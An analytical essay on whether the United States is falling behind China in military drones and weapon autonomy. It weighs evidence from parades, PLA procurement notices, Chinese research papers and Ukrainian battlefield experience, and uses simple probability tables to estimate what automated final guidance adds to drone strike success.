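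The American company General Atomics has made at least as much progress with a simpler method. In July 2025 it launched Switchblade 600 attack drones from an MQ-9A, a large drone that has been in service for years. Switchblade 600s made up most of Replicator's deliveries.

### Loitering munitions

China bought a loitering munition, Israel's radar-hunting Harpy, in the 1990s, and in 2017 it paraded the ASN-301, which closely resembles the Harpy. Chinese companies also sell small tube-launched loitering munitions in the same broad category as the Switchblade.

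The number of drones China is buying is disputed. In late 2024, trade publications reported that Poly Technologies, a state-owned arms company, had a government order for nearly a million light attack drones, with delivery by 2026. The figure is often repeated, but it seems to trace back to one company's claim rather than a published contract. If it is correct, the order is about five times what the Pentagon expected to have ordered through its Drone Dominance programme by February 2027. A million drones is also only two months of Ukrainian production, so the figure is plausible given China's factories.

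There is better evidence that Chinese soldiers are training both with and against small drones. State television has shown troops taking cover from drones that pilots steer through a nose camera, and practising attacks on armoured vehicles and defensive positions. In one October exercise, participants defended against more than 20 drone operators and compared radio signals with a database of over 800 commercial drone models. These details come from *الصين تستعد لحروب المستقبل بأسلحة غير تقليدية*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan about a study by Lee and Bondar, discussed below. Footage of a few units can't show how widespread such training is.

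### Vehicles at sea and on land

China paraded a large underwater drone in 2019 and two bigger designs in 2025. It exhibited the Killer Whale, an uncrewed warship of about 500 tonnes, at Zhuhai in 2024. In early 2025 Chinese researchers claimed to have built the Feyi, a drone that a submarine can launch and recover and that can pass repeatedly between water and air. The Pentagon's report repeats the claim without endorsing it.

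This evidence doesn't establish that China's navy could send these vehicles on missions now. Underwater drones are especially hard to judge because satellite images can show how many are at a pier but not how well they work at sea. They have to run for weeks without maintenance, and radio barely reaches them underwater. The United States has struggled with underwater drones too, and the US Navy's submarine-sized Orca ran years late. American surface drones have a better public record. Four of them crossed the Pacific to Japan in 2023 with small crews or none aboard.

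On land, the PLA has shown tracked vehicles and four-legged robots, and in 2025 state television filmed soldiers using the robots in exercises. The robots can carry a rifle or look around corners ahead of soldiers. Both the vehicles and the robots would have to cross the Taiwan Strait by ship, so they could affect a war over Taiwan only after a successful landing.

### Motors, magnets and export controls

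China's strongest claim to a lead is in manufacturing. By most outside estimates, Chinese companies make at least 70% of the world's civilian drones, and DJI of Shenzhen is by far the largest of them. China also makes more than three quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries and about nine tenths of its strong rare-earth magnets. Estimates of its share of small motors are less reliable, but each motor needs those magnets.

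These shares matter because a small attack drone is a simple object, made up of a frame, usually four motors, a battery, a camera, a link to its pilot and a circuit board that keeps it level. Ukraine needs about two million motors a month to build 500,000 drones. A country that wants to build on that scale without China has to replace the motor factories, the magnet factories that supply them and the plants that refine the metals.

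Beijing has used this position to restrict exports of drones and their parts. From September 2023 it required export licences for some drone engines, infrared cameras, lasers and radio equipment, and it barred exporters from selling any civilian drone for military use. In October 2024 it imposed sanctions on Skydio, an American company that had sold drones to Taiwan's fire service. Skydio lost its main battery supplier and had to limit customers to one battery per drone for some months. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for magnets containing certain rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which help motor magnets keep their strength when hot.

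The Skydio case shows that cutting off exports hurts customers immediately but also gives them a reason to find another supplier, so a second cut-off works less well. China would gain the most by stopping exports at the start of a war, before American factories had caught up.

The Pentagon reports that China exports parts, especially microelectronics and small turbojet engines, that Russia uses in military drones for its war in Ukraine. Within China, a policy called military-civil fusion connects companies to the armed forces through research funds, state laboratories, industrial parks and conferences. Xi put himself in charge of the policy in 2017. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) treats civilian data from China's drone companies and institutes as better evidence about future weapons than guesses about the Communist Party's intentions.

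In a 2025 study translated by a US Army research centre, two PLA officers, Colonel Zhao Hui and Major Zhang Yicheng, envisage mobilising millions of civilian drones in wartime, according to Gertz, in *China shifting military forces to advanced drone warfare(Ⅰ)*. Manufacturers' technicians would join combat units, and civilian drones could go to the front "with only minor modifications", as quoted by Gertz, in *China shifting military forces to advanced drone warfare(Ⅱ)*. This is a proposal by two officers in a paper about political work, and it doesn't prove that the PLA has such a plan ready.

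Chinese owners had registered about 2.2 million civilian drones by the end of 2024, a number Ukraine makes in a little over four months. Most would be useless at the start of a war over Taiwan, because the strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest and a typical small quadcopter flies for half an hour. They would be useful for spotting targets from ships, or to troops who had already landed. China's factories, which could make millions more, are a much more important military resource than the drones civilians already own.

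China's advantage in small drones does not extend to engines for larger aircraft, a weakness that matters much more for a ten-tonne jet than for a quadcopter. The Pentagon expects China's progress on these engines to be gradual, after a history of delays, and in 2024 China still imported some engines from Russia and Ukraine.

Spending on equipment also suggests that China is arming fast. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026) describes an estimate by Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington consultancy. The estimate put Chinese purchases at about $158 billion in 2024, $6 billion more than the Pentagon's, according to UNIAN's *Китай остаточно випередив США за закупівлею зброї для армії*. Total American military spending was still nearly three times China's in 2025, according to a Swedish research institute, but the United States spends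 a larger share of its money on pay, upkeep and operations. The consultancy's estimate covers all equipment, including ships and missiles, so it doesn't support any particular claim about drones.

Looser rules on autonomy would not close the manufacturing gap, because Directive 3000.09 does not affect who refines dysprosium or winds motors. A good counterargument is that a country that can't match its rival's numbers has more reason to use software to make each drone more effective. Ukrainian figures for AI-assisted navigation suggest that one assisted drone does the work of about five unassisted ones. But the directive already allows that kind of assistance without senior review, so this is an argument against the directive only if letting drones choose their own targets adds much more.

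### Purges and a long peace

Corruption has been widespread in the same industry. According to a Pentagon report, Chinese authorities had investigated or removed at least 26 current and former managers at state-owned arms suppliers. In March 2025, the authorities arrested Tan Ruisong, the former head of AVIC, the state aircraft company behind many of China's military drones. They had begun investigating the lead designer of the J-20 fighter two months earlier.

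Some of the corruption led to faulty equipment. American officials link it to missile silos with malfunctioning lids, and possibly to a new submarine that sank beside its pier. In March 2024 General He Weidong, one of the PLA's two most senior officers, complained about low-quality equipment and false reports to the leadership. A year later the authorities reportedly detained him too, and the party expelled him in October 2025.

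False reports matter because outsiders' estimates often start from Chinese claims. If commanders in Beijing can't trust what factories tell them, a television commentator's statement that a drone is ready for combat deserves even less trust. The Pentagon expects the purges to disrupt the PLA in the short term and possibly improve it later, and it notes that the PLA kept moving towards its 2027 goals throughout.

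China's armed forces have not fought a major war since they invaded Vietnam in 1979, and Chinese leaders themselves worry about this. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) takes its title from a Chinese phrase for the complacency of an army that has gone too long without fighting. It draws on accounts from sailors, pilots and soldiers from several countries who had dealt with the PLA, and has a chapter on how to exploit the PLA's weaknesses.

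Chinese-made drones have seen more combat than Chinese crews have. China has supplied strike-capable drones to at least ten countries, including Iraq, Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates, and several buyers have used them in combat. Manufacturers can learn from these customers which parts break, but not how well a PLA staff would coordinate hundreds of drones with ships and missiles while the United States was jamming them.

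The PLA tries to make up for its inexperience by studying the war in Ukraine. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar, 2026) traces how Chinese analysts notice new methods there and how the PLA turns them into training and purchases. Al Bayan reports that the study used more than 90 Chinese-language sources and found that analysts spot a new method after about four months on average. A documented change in training, equipment or organisation usually takes a year or more. That is quick for a peacetime army but slow compared with the war, where software and jamming can change within weeks.

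China's command structure may also limit how well it can use its drones. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in the PLA's own newspaper have argued that drone warfare moves too fast for China's chain of command. If they are right, more drones would help China less than one would expect from the production figures.

### Who leads in each class

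These judgments use public evidence up to early December 2026 and leave aside how autonomous the drones are.

| Class | Best evidence on the Chinese side | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Wingmen for fighters | Paraded; Janes thinks two designs are prototypes for operational testing | Roughly level |
| Stealth attack drones | GJ-11s seen at an air base; a GJ-21 flown from a ship | China, among aircraft that either side has disclosed |
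| Large reconnaissance drones | On patrol over disputed waters | The United States in experience; China in the variety of new designs |
| Drones that release smaller ones | One large carrier flown | Neither, though the United States has launched Switchblades from a drone in service |
| Loitering munitions | Paraded since 2017; a very large order reported but unconfirmed | The United States in combat use; China in the ability to make more |
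| Surface vessels | Exhibited | The United States, narrowly, because of its long voyages |
| Underwater drones | Paraded in 2019 and 2025 | Unclear |
| Ground vehicles | Paraded and used in exercises | Neither |
| Small drones and their parts | Most of the world's supply | China, by a wide margin |

In April 2024 Paul Scharre told the reporter Bajak that he thought China and the United States were roughly equal in drone swarms. Song told Bajak that the United States had stronger basic science and technology. Since then, China's claim in stealth attack drones has grown stronger and its prototypes have become much more visible. These developments support the view that America has fallen behind in motors, magnets and batteries, but not in military drones generally.

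The judgment on stealth attack drones is the most likely to be wrong. The United States flew the RQ-170, a stealthy reconnaissance drone, for years before admitting its existence in 2009, and it could be hiding an armed successor now. China could also have more GJ-11s than satellites have photographed outdoors.

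## How much autonomy Chinese weapons have

China has probably had a weapon that picks its own targets for more than 25 years, since it bought the radar-hunting Harpy. But the Harpy can attack only things that broadcast like a radar, so it needs very little intelligence to choose a target. Americans who fear falling behind usually have a more capable weapon in mind, such as a drone that uses a camera to tell a missile launcher from a bus and attacks without human approval.

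There appears to be no public proof that Chinese units have a drone like that. Jacob Stokes of CNAS, a Washington think tank, said of the PLA's weapons that "none of it appears to have meaningful levels of autonomy enabled by AI", as quoted in CNAS's *How AI is changing warfare* (2024). That judgment dates from July 2024, and China has shown much new equipment since. But the evidence about its software is nearly all indirect. It comes from television footage, procurement notices, academic papers, patents, sales material and articles by officers, all of which are easy to overinterpret.

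### Swarms on state television

The boldest Chinese claim comes from an official 2023 documentary. Bajak reported that, according to the film, dozens of drones "self-healed" after jamming cut their communications. The film said they regrouped, switched to guiding themselves and completed a search-and-destroy mission unaided, blowing themselves up on a target.

That description fits both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. If an operator had marked the target before the jamming began, the drones only had to stay together, keep flying and recognise it again, which would make them semi-autonomous, like Ukraine's in Operation Spiderweb. But if they took off with only a general description, such as "any air-defence vehicle", and attacked one that no operator had selected, they were autonomous. Telling which they were would require knowing what instructions the drones carried at take-off. It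 would also help to know how many attempts the PLA made and whether the target stood alone in an empty field. The documentary was made to impress the public, so it is unlikely to reveal these details.

In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA institution, were testing swarm software on real aircraft and that one operator could control more than 200 drones. The drones flew in formation and divided up tasks such as watching several targets at once. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), cites this as a sign that ideas about swarms have reached physical aircraft. It still describes Chinese swarms as under active development rather than mature.

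The figure of 200 drones is weak evidence of autonomy. Chinese companies fly more than 10,000 drones at once in light shows, where each drone follows a path programmed in advance. A better measure would be how well a swarm adapts when the plan fails. Watching several targets also doesn't test whether the drones can decide which to attack.

In April 2024, the analysts, drone makers and AI researchers Bajak consulted did not expect either country to have fully capable, combat-ready swarms for about five years, though they thought a breakthrough could come sooner. The televised test is consistent with that forecast.

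### What the PLA asks companies for

Procurement notices are better evidence than footage, because a military unit writes them to buy something it wants. The unit posts a request, companies bid, and the unit announces a winner. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has published three studies of these documents.

*Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a CSET study by Ryan Fedasiuk and two colleagues, sorted 343 AI-related contracts from April to November 2020 into seven kinds of use. Command systems and automated targeting software were the least common purchases, and most of them seemed meant to help people decide rather than replace them. The study warned that the PLA might put semi-autonomous or fully autonomous software on board its weapons to make up for vulnerable networks. CSET released the contract notices as *Raw Data Used in the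 Production of Harnessed Lightning*, so anyone can check how the researchers sorted them.

The second study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), was much larger. It covers 2,857 notices of contracts awarded to 1,560 organisations in 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 notices that gave a price came to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. Some notices from early 2023 are missing, so the fairest comparison is between the last eight months of each year. The count for those months rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. McFaul and colleagues call this a 16% increase, but their figures work out at 20%.

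CSET assembled its collection of 1,039 notices differently from its earlier collection of 343 from eight months of 2020, and the later one uses a definition of "AI-related" broad enough to include virtual-reality equipment and data storage. The two counts therefore don't show that the PLA's AI purchases tripled.

The third study, *China’s Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), drew on more than 9,000 PLA requests from 2023 and 2024. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles (320 kilometres). That range would reach from the nearest part of the Chinese coast across the strait and the whole width of Taiwan. Other requests were for ways to pass data around swarms made up of different kinds of drone.

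The PLA also asked for targeting software for use on land, at sea and in space. Most of these requests were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few were for assessing damage after a strike. So the PLA was mostly asking for targeting software of a kind that American weapons can already use without senior review, as long as an operator selects the target.

All three collections leave out secret contracts. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons, and they set aside most requests for autonomous vehicles, which they plan to cover later. China's GJ-11 stealth drone could therefore have software that picks its own targets, and these studies would not show it.

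The requests also don't show whether a company delivered anything that worked. Most had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months, which suggests the PLA was trying out ideas and expected some to fail. The documents are no longer online and CSET does not cite them individually, so outsiders can't check CSET's interpretation of them, though they can for the 2020 contracts.

McFaul said that "the sheer ambition" of the purchases surprised him, according to CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*. Procurement documents are best as evidence of what the PLA wants, and short summaries often make it unclear whether it already has a weapon. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China’s army wants to weaponize AI* mentions "autonomous decision-making systems" among Beijing's experiments. This fairly describes the requests, but a hurried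 reader could think it describes the PLA's equipment.

### Papers, patents and sales material

Chinese military universities publish a great deal about autonomy. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles, most from 2024 and 2025, in 16 PLA-linked journals. In these articles, researchers proposed ways to recognise targets, track ships, keep drones in formation and divide targets among the members of a swarm. Four researchers at the PLA Air Force Engineering University had earlier worked on predicting what an approaching drone has been sent to do, so that a defender doesn't waste a missile on a decoy.

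A typical engineering paper reports that a new method beat an older one, often only in simulation. It shows that a team understands a problem, not that the team has solved it. The steady flow of papers on keeping a swarm together suggests that nobody has fully solved that problem, an inference Wang and colleagues also draw. But published papers could also understate Chinese capability, because the PLA may forbid its best engineers to publish.

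Patents are even weaker evidence, because an inventor can patent a method without building a weapon. Engineers at Beihang University, which has close ties to the defence industry, have patented a method for drones to choose targets by singling out vulnerable opponents, as hawks do. The patent doesn't show that anyone has put this method on an armed drone. Chinese universities have also rewarded staff for filing patents, so the number of patents is a poor measure of the number of working systems.

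Companies have the clearest reason to exaggerate how autonomous their weapons are. In November 2019 Mark Esper, then the US defence secretary, warned that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including for lethal strikes. A seller can use that phrase for a drone that takes off, follows a route and lands by itself, and a customer may learn only later that a person still has to choose the target.

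*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 examples of military AI systems from several countries and separates those in use from those only demonstrated, based on public information from 2019 to 2024. All four Russian examples were in use, while all three Chinese ones had only been demonstrated. Even "demonstrated" overstated the progress of one of them, the Jetank drone carrier (also called the Jiutian), which did not fly until December 2025. The list is illustrative and could easily have missed Chinese systems in service.

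### Commercial AI models in the PLA

Another of the three Chinese examples is ChatBIT, a military chatbot. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built it on a version of Llama, a language model that the American company Meta lets anyone download. The PLA has since turned to Chinese models. Probasco and colleagues found requests to install models from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, and Reuters reported in October 2025 that the state arms maker Norinco had promoted a self-driving support vehicle that used one.

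These reports show that the PLA can get useful AI without developing its own, and that American companies can't easily prevent it. They show little about weapons that choose their own targets. A language model can summarise intelligence, translate Ukrainian documents or suggest a plan, and officers could then use its output to decide what to attack. The Pentagon used Claude in a similar way, and nobody in that dispute presented this as evidence that American drones were choosing their own targets.

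### What Chinese experts say is missing

Chinese specialists have described their own side's difficulties in detail. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick read 130 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People at the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of these, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote another 16. Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead. A group at Tsinghua University called Chinese military intelligence (meaning machine intelligence) "still in its infancy", which Bresnick considers an exaggeration.

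To build the launcher-hunting drone described earlier, a Chinese engineer would first need data. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy said that some military records existed only on paper. Others complained that the PLA's services shared data badly and kept poor track of what they had. China has no recent combat footage of its own, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of war. Even good battle footage would be hard to label, because an enemy tries to disguise what the camera sees.

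The drones in a swarm must also constantly exchange information with each other, whereas a single remotely controlled drone needs only one link to its pilot. An enemy will jam the swarm's communications. Several authors wanted networks that could reorganise themselves as drones were lost. Wang and colleagues found PLA researchers still working on bandwidth, delays and interference in 2024 and 2025.

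Testing also worried the experts. Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face, and the experts said that China had no agreed standards for testing such weapons. The engineer would have to test the launcher hunter alone and then in a swarm, since drones that work well separately may not work well together. The United States has the same difficulty, but it has a directive that specifies which tests to run.

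Finally, the experts did not fully trust the machines. They wrote that current AI could not reliably tell fighters from civilians, that its reasoning was hard to explain, and that small changes to an image could fool it. Some feared that a machine might attack friendly troops or civilians, or escalate a war by mistake. A few wanted restrictions on military AI because people might lose control of it.

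A shortage of advanced chips adds to these problems, though it probably affects drones less than other military AI. Bresnick writes in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that China still depends on foreign chips for high-end AI and that American export controls have slowed it to some degree. The PLA's requests for Nvidia and AMD chips suggest that it prefers American hardware. But a drone's recognition software can run on a small board. When Ukrainian intelligence examined Russia's V2U drone, it found a Chinese-made minicomputer with an Nvidia module sold for civilian robots. Export controls are better at limiting the huge data centres that train and run large models than at keeping every such module out of drones.

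There are reasons to discount these admissions. The articles are at least four years old, and AI has improved greatly since 2022. Many of the authors had no access to secret programmes. Saying that their country is behind also helps researchers ask for money, as it does in Washington. On the other hand, openly criticising the PLA can damage a career, so some authors may have left out the worst problems. Bresnick allowed for this by treating recommendations as signs of weakness, but an author who recommends better sensors may not think the current ones are inadequate.

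### Who may decide to attack

The claim that nothing comparable to Directive 3000.09 binds China is correct as far as published rules go. China may have secret rules, but an American planner could hardly rely on them. The PLA has made "intelligentization", its word for building AI into the armed forces, a central aim, but as of June 2024 it had issued no official guidance on how it would use AI in combat. In diplomatic talks, China has called for banning only a very narrow class of autonomous weapons.

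The PLA is the army of the Communist Party and has a strong tradition against delegating decisions, which gives the Party reason to hesitate before letting drones act alone. A political commissar shares authority with the commander of each sizeable unit, and Party committees settle important questions together. Writers in the PLA's own newspaper have complained that this is too slow for drone warfare. Bresnick thinks centralised decisions could also stop the PLA from making good use of AI that advises commanders, since fast advice helps little if an officer must wait for permission to act on it.

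Some Chinese military writers argue directly for keeping people in command. They say that AI should assist commanders and not replace them, partly because a machine can't take responsibility for a decision. Many of the experts in Bresnick's sample feared that AI could cause "rapid, uncontrollable, and potentially catastrophic" escalation, in his words, quoted in CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*

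Wang and colleagues came to almost the opposite conclusion about PLA writing. Their newer and more narrowly military sample contained little discussion of escalation or of AI acting beyond human control. Attitudes may have hardened, or censors may have become stricter, but much of the difference could come from how the researchers chose their articles. Bresnick searched for papers that combined AI with terms such as "strategic stability" and "deterrence", which tend to be used by people who are worried about stability. Wang and colleagues relied heavily on technical journals, where an author explaining how to keep 50 drones in formation has little reason to discuss nuclear war. Neither sample can establish what the PLA as a whole believes.

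Party control also differs from the American limit. The directive requires that commanders be able to exercise judgment over a weapon's use and that the weapon work as intended, while the party mainly wants to be sure that the people giving orders are loyal and obedient. The party could accept a drone with orders from Beijing to sink any American warship in a certain stretch of sea, because the drone won't question the order or defect.

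### Why the PLA might automate anyway

The same distrust of officers can push the PLA towards machines. PLA commentators have complained for years about the "five incapables", officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to compensate for such weaknesses. Its recent purges have probably increased the leadership's doubts about its commanders.

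Some officers want AI to do much more than advise. Two authors from an air-defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, described a system that would list targets as they appeared, choose the best weapon for each, assign the strikes and finish by "autonomously closing the kill chain". The PLA's main newspaper published one or two articles a month on AI and the kill chain during the period that Wang and colleagues studied. But these articles are closer to proposals than orders, and officers who write them are also showing enthusiasm for one of Xi Jinping's priorities.

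Jamming is a more practical reason for autonomy. Some of the writers Bresnick read wanted more of it because they expected to lose their communications. Swarm size is another reason. If 200 drones each needed approval to attack and one operator spent 15 seconds on each, the last approval would come after 50 minutes. The PLA could add operators or let one person approve a group of targets at once, but the larger the swarm, the more tempting it would be to let the software choose the targets.

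CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* summarises an article in *The Diplomat* that takes this reading furthest. The article describes PLA-linked research on lethal autonomous swarms for fighting in cities, perhaps in Taiwan, and claims that the PLA seeks to delegate battlefield decisions to AI with minimal human oversight. Autonomy would be attractive in cities because buildings block radio signals, but fighting there would also expose its weaknesses, since the drones would have to tell soldiers from residents whom Beijing regards as its own citizens. The research shows that people linked to the PLA are exploring the idea, but not that the leadership has accepted it.

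These pressures favour different kinds of software. A leadership that distrusts its officers would want software that sends more information to headquarters and more orders back, but this depends on radio contact. Jamming favours drones that can act after losing contact. The PLA can pursue both in peacetime, but in a war it might have to choose between drones that wait for orders they can't receive and drones that attack without them, and many armies in that position would let the drones attack.

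Wang and colleagues think that existing AI is much better suited to the early steps of the kill chain, such as spotting and classifying targets, than to tactical decisions, because it lacks a reliable model of how the world works. They were writing about the AI of late 2025, and later systems may not have this limit. They also accept that some attacks are simple enough for current software. For example, a warship alone on the open sea is an easier target than a launcher parked among trucks.

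### Which claims hold up

| Claim about China | Judgment as of early December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| It has radar-hunting weapons that select their own targets | Well supported | It bought the Harpy and paraded a close copy |
| It is testing swarms and software that finds and tracks targets | Well supported | Requests, papers and televised tests all agree |
| Its own experts saw serious obstacles | Well supported up to 2022 | Later writing confirms some of them, especially in data and networks |
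| Some of its drones can finish an attack after losing contact | Plausible | Its military claims this, and other countries' drones can do it |
| Its secret programmes are further along than its public ones | Plausible | This is usual for any military, but nobody outside can say how far |
| It would loosen human control during a war | Plausible | Jamming and large swarms would make this attractive |
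| Its units have large numbers of AI drones that choose their own targets | Unsupported | No test, contract or captured weapon made public shows it |
| It leads the United States in autonomy | Unsupported | The evidence of a lead is about factories and airframes |
| It is holding back on principle | Unsupported | Unsolved technical problems and party control explain the same facts |

The second premise of the falling-behind argument is therefore half right. China has no published rule like the American directive, and its military plainly wants more autonomy in its weapons. But technical difficulty, more than deliberate restraint, currently holds the PLA back. Better software and more data could remove the technical obstacles within a few years. The party's wish to control every important decision may last longer, since it has already survived several rounds of military reform.

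American officials who say that China is ahead in autonomy have mostly pointed to aircraft on trucks, though they may know more than the public does. The wreck of a Chinese drone recovered from a battlefield would be much better evidence, because investigators could look for a processor able to recognise targets, and perhaps for a stored list of targets. China sells armed drones to countries that use them in combat, so such a wreck could turn up without a war over Taiwan.

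## What a lead in autonomy would be worth in a war

Even if China doesn't lead in autonomy today, it could in a few years. The falling-behind argument depends on the assumption that such a lead would help China win a war or tempt it to start one. The war in Ukraine has produced some evidence of how autonomy affects the performance of a single drone, but the only evidence about a war over Taiwan comes from war games and calculations.

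### The last kilometre of the flight

Small attack drones often fail just before they reach the target. Hills and buildings block the radio signal as the drone comes down, and portable jammers near valuable targets cut the link within 200 to 300 metres. The pilot's video may also lag by two or three seconds, during which a truck doing 60 kilometres an hour travels 33 to 50 metres. Kateryna Bondar describes these problems in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with drone makers.

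Automated final guidance gets around all three. The pilot finds a target on the screen and flips a switch, and software on the drone then tracks the target from frame to frame and steers the drone into it. Pilots can often hand over control from about a kilometre away, so the drone is already flying itself when it reaches the jammer. One Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, makes a camera and small computer that do this for $50 to $100.

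Such a drone is semi-autonomous, like the early Switchblade 600. An autonomous drone could also search for targets after losing contact, which matters if the target has moved or the jamming starts long before the drone arrives.

Autonomy can also save labour. One small drone strike takes three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who approves the attack, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a CSIS paper by Bondar and Matt Mande. Sending 100 drones at once would therefore take 300 to 600 people, or 30 to 60 if each crew could handle ten drones. Ukrainian units were not close to this when Bondar did her interviews, as they had tried swarms only in small experiments.

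### How good the Ukrainian figures are

Steckler's figure for how much AI assistance raises drones' strike success rate, from 10–20% to 70–80%, comes from Bondar's interviews. People from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies told her it was right. But it is an estimate, and companies that sell guidance have a reason to give a high one. Success can also mean hitting within a "reasonable radius", which may disable a tank without destroying it. According to the same interviews, highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50% of the time without guidance, so they have less to gain from it.

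Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian team flying attack drones with nose cameras, known as FPV (first-person view) drones. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025), he reports that, by his count, 43% of his team's sorties hit the intended target and exploded. The rate falls to between 20% and 30% if it includes missions the team had to turn down because of weather, faults or interference.

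Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31% of sorties. If automated guidance had saved all of those drones, the hit rate would have been 74%, which is within Bondar's range. Her figure is therefore believable as a best case, but a team like Jajcay's would have improved its hit rate by a factor of 1.7 rather than the factor of five that people often infer. Guidance also couldn't have fixed the faults that a quarter of his drones had before take-off, or the explosive charges that failed to go off in about 10% of sorties.

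Jajcay also found that most of his team's targets had already been hit by another weapon, usually a mortar or a bomb from a reusable drone. Fewer than one sortie in ten did something only an FPV drone could do. Each sortie cost about $500, while a mortar shell costs less than $100. A better hit rate is worth little if a cheaper weapon could have done the same job. This is one team's experience in one sector, and guidance and jamming have both changed since.

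Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, or 0.5% of all the drones it bought that year, though Bondar cautioned that the real number might be much higher. She estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2025). So the first three years of the war mostly show what drones can do without AI guidance.

### Fifteen drones or two

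The difference in hit rates matters because commanders usually send several drones at a target. If each drone hits with probability p, and its success doesn't depend on the others, the chance that at least one of n drones hits is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows how many drones a commander needs for at least a 90% chance. The costs use Jajcay's $500 per sortie, plus $100 for guidance in the last row.

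| Hit rate of each drone | Drones needed | Chance of at least one hit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% (middle of Bondar's range without guidance) | 15 | 91% | $7,500 |
| 43% (Jajcay's team) | 5 | 94% | $2,500 |
| 75% (middle of Bondar's range with guidance) | 2 | 94% | $1,200 |

Bondar reports a smaller reduction in drones per target, from eight or nine to one or two. At a 15% hit rate, eight or nine drones have only about a 75% chance of scoring a hit, so units may accept less than a 90% chance or have better pilots than the average suggests.

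The gains from better guidance shrink quickly. Raising the hit rate from 15% to 75% multiplies the number of hits by five, but raising it from 75% to 90% adds only a fifth. A rival stuck at 75% could match that by sending 120 drones for every 100 its opponent sends. Having somewhat better guidance than the enemy is therefore worth much less than having final guidance at all, especially if the enemy has more factories.

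### When drones fail together

The formula assumes that one drone's failure tells the commander nothing about the next. In a war it often does.

Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and fake artillery. If there is a 30% chance that a tank is fake, the chance of hitting a real one can't exceed 70%, however many drones the unit sends. Bondar reports that software can spot some decoys that fool people, but developers have to keep retraining it as the enemy changes disguises.

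A shared software fault is worse because it can affect every target at once. Suppose a drone's guidance hits 94% of the time on four days out of five, but always misses on the fifth because it meets a new kind of camouflage. Its average is still 75%. Two drones would have a 94% chance of at least one hit if their misses were independent, but with the shared fault they have about 80%, and a hundred drones do no better. Pilots make more varied mistakes, so they are less likely to all fail on the same day. A commander who needs 90% certainty would have to keep a different kind of weapon in reserve.

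Interceptors make drones depend on each other in another way, because a defender who fires at one drone has fewer interceptors left for the next. When Ukraine sends 100 to 150 long-range drones at a well-defended Russian target, about 10 arrive, according to research by the British defence think tank RUSI, described in dev.ua's *russian air defense misses approximately 10% of strike drones during attacks*. Those 10 get through partly because the others keep the defences busy, so the defenders might shoot down every drone in an attack of 22. A planner who assumed that each drone had a separate 10% chance would put the chance of at least one hit for that attack at 90%. Against such defences, the number of drones can matter more than their software.

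### Drones in a war over Taiwan

A war over Taiwan would be very different because the distances would be longer and the targets larger. Jajcay's drones flew up to about 10 kilometres and carried at most 1.5 kilograms of explosive. Taiwanese soldiers could use drones like these against landing craft near the beach. But American drones launched from Guam would have to fly roughly 2,700 kilometres and carry a much bigger warhead to damage a warship, so they would cost more and there would be fewer of them.

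Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, still wants to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape". The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) quotes him saying this would make the Chinese "utterly miserable for a month" and gain time for everything else.

*Swarms over the Strait* (2024), a CNAS report by Stacie Pettyjohn, Hannah Dennis and Molly Campbell, draws on data on military drone transfers from 1995 to 2023, case studies of drone use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and a tabletop war game held to develop ways of using drones around Taiwan. It concludes that China was better placed to use drones than America or Taiwan, because it already had a large and varied fleet and was much closer to Taiwan than America was. It also concludes that drones alone would not win the war for the United States. In the wars studied, drones had made the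 most difference by finding targets for artillery and other weapons.

The study recommends autonomous attack drones against ships, but says "relatively simple autonomy" would be enough. The exercise was meant to produce ideas, so it can't show how much a side gains from having better software than its enemy.

The War Zone's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames* reports that large numbers of cheap, networked and highly autonomous drones were decisive in defending Taiwan in Air Force war games. Those drones had all of these traits at once, and a cheap, numerous and networked swarm might do nearly as well with less autonomy. In a 2020 RAND report, hundreds of networked drones guide American long-range missiles towards the invasion fleet, so the missiles would do most of the damage.

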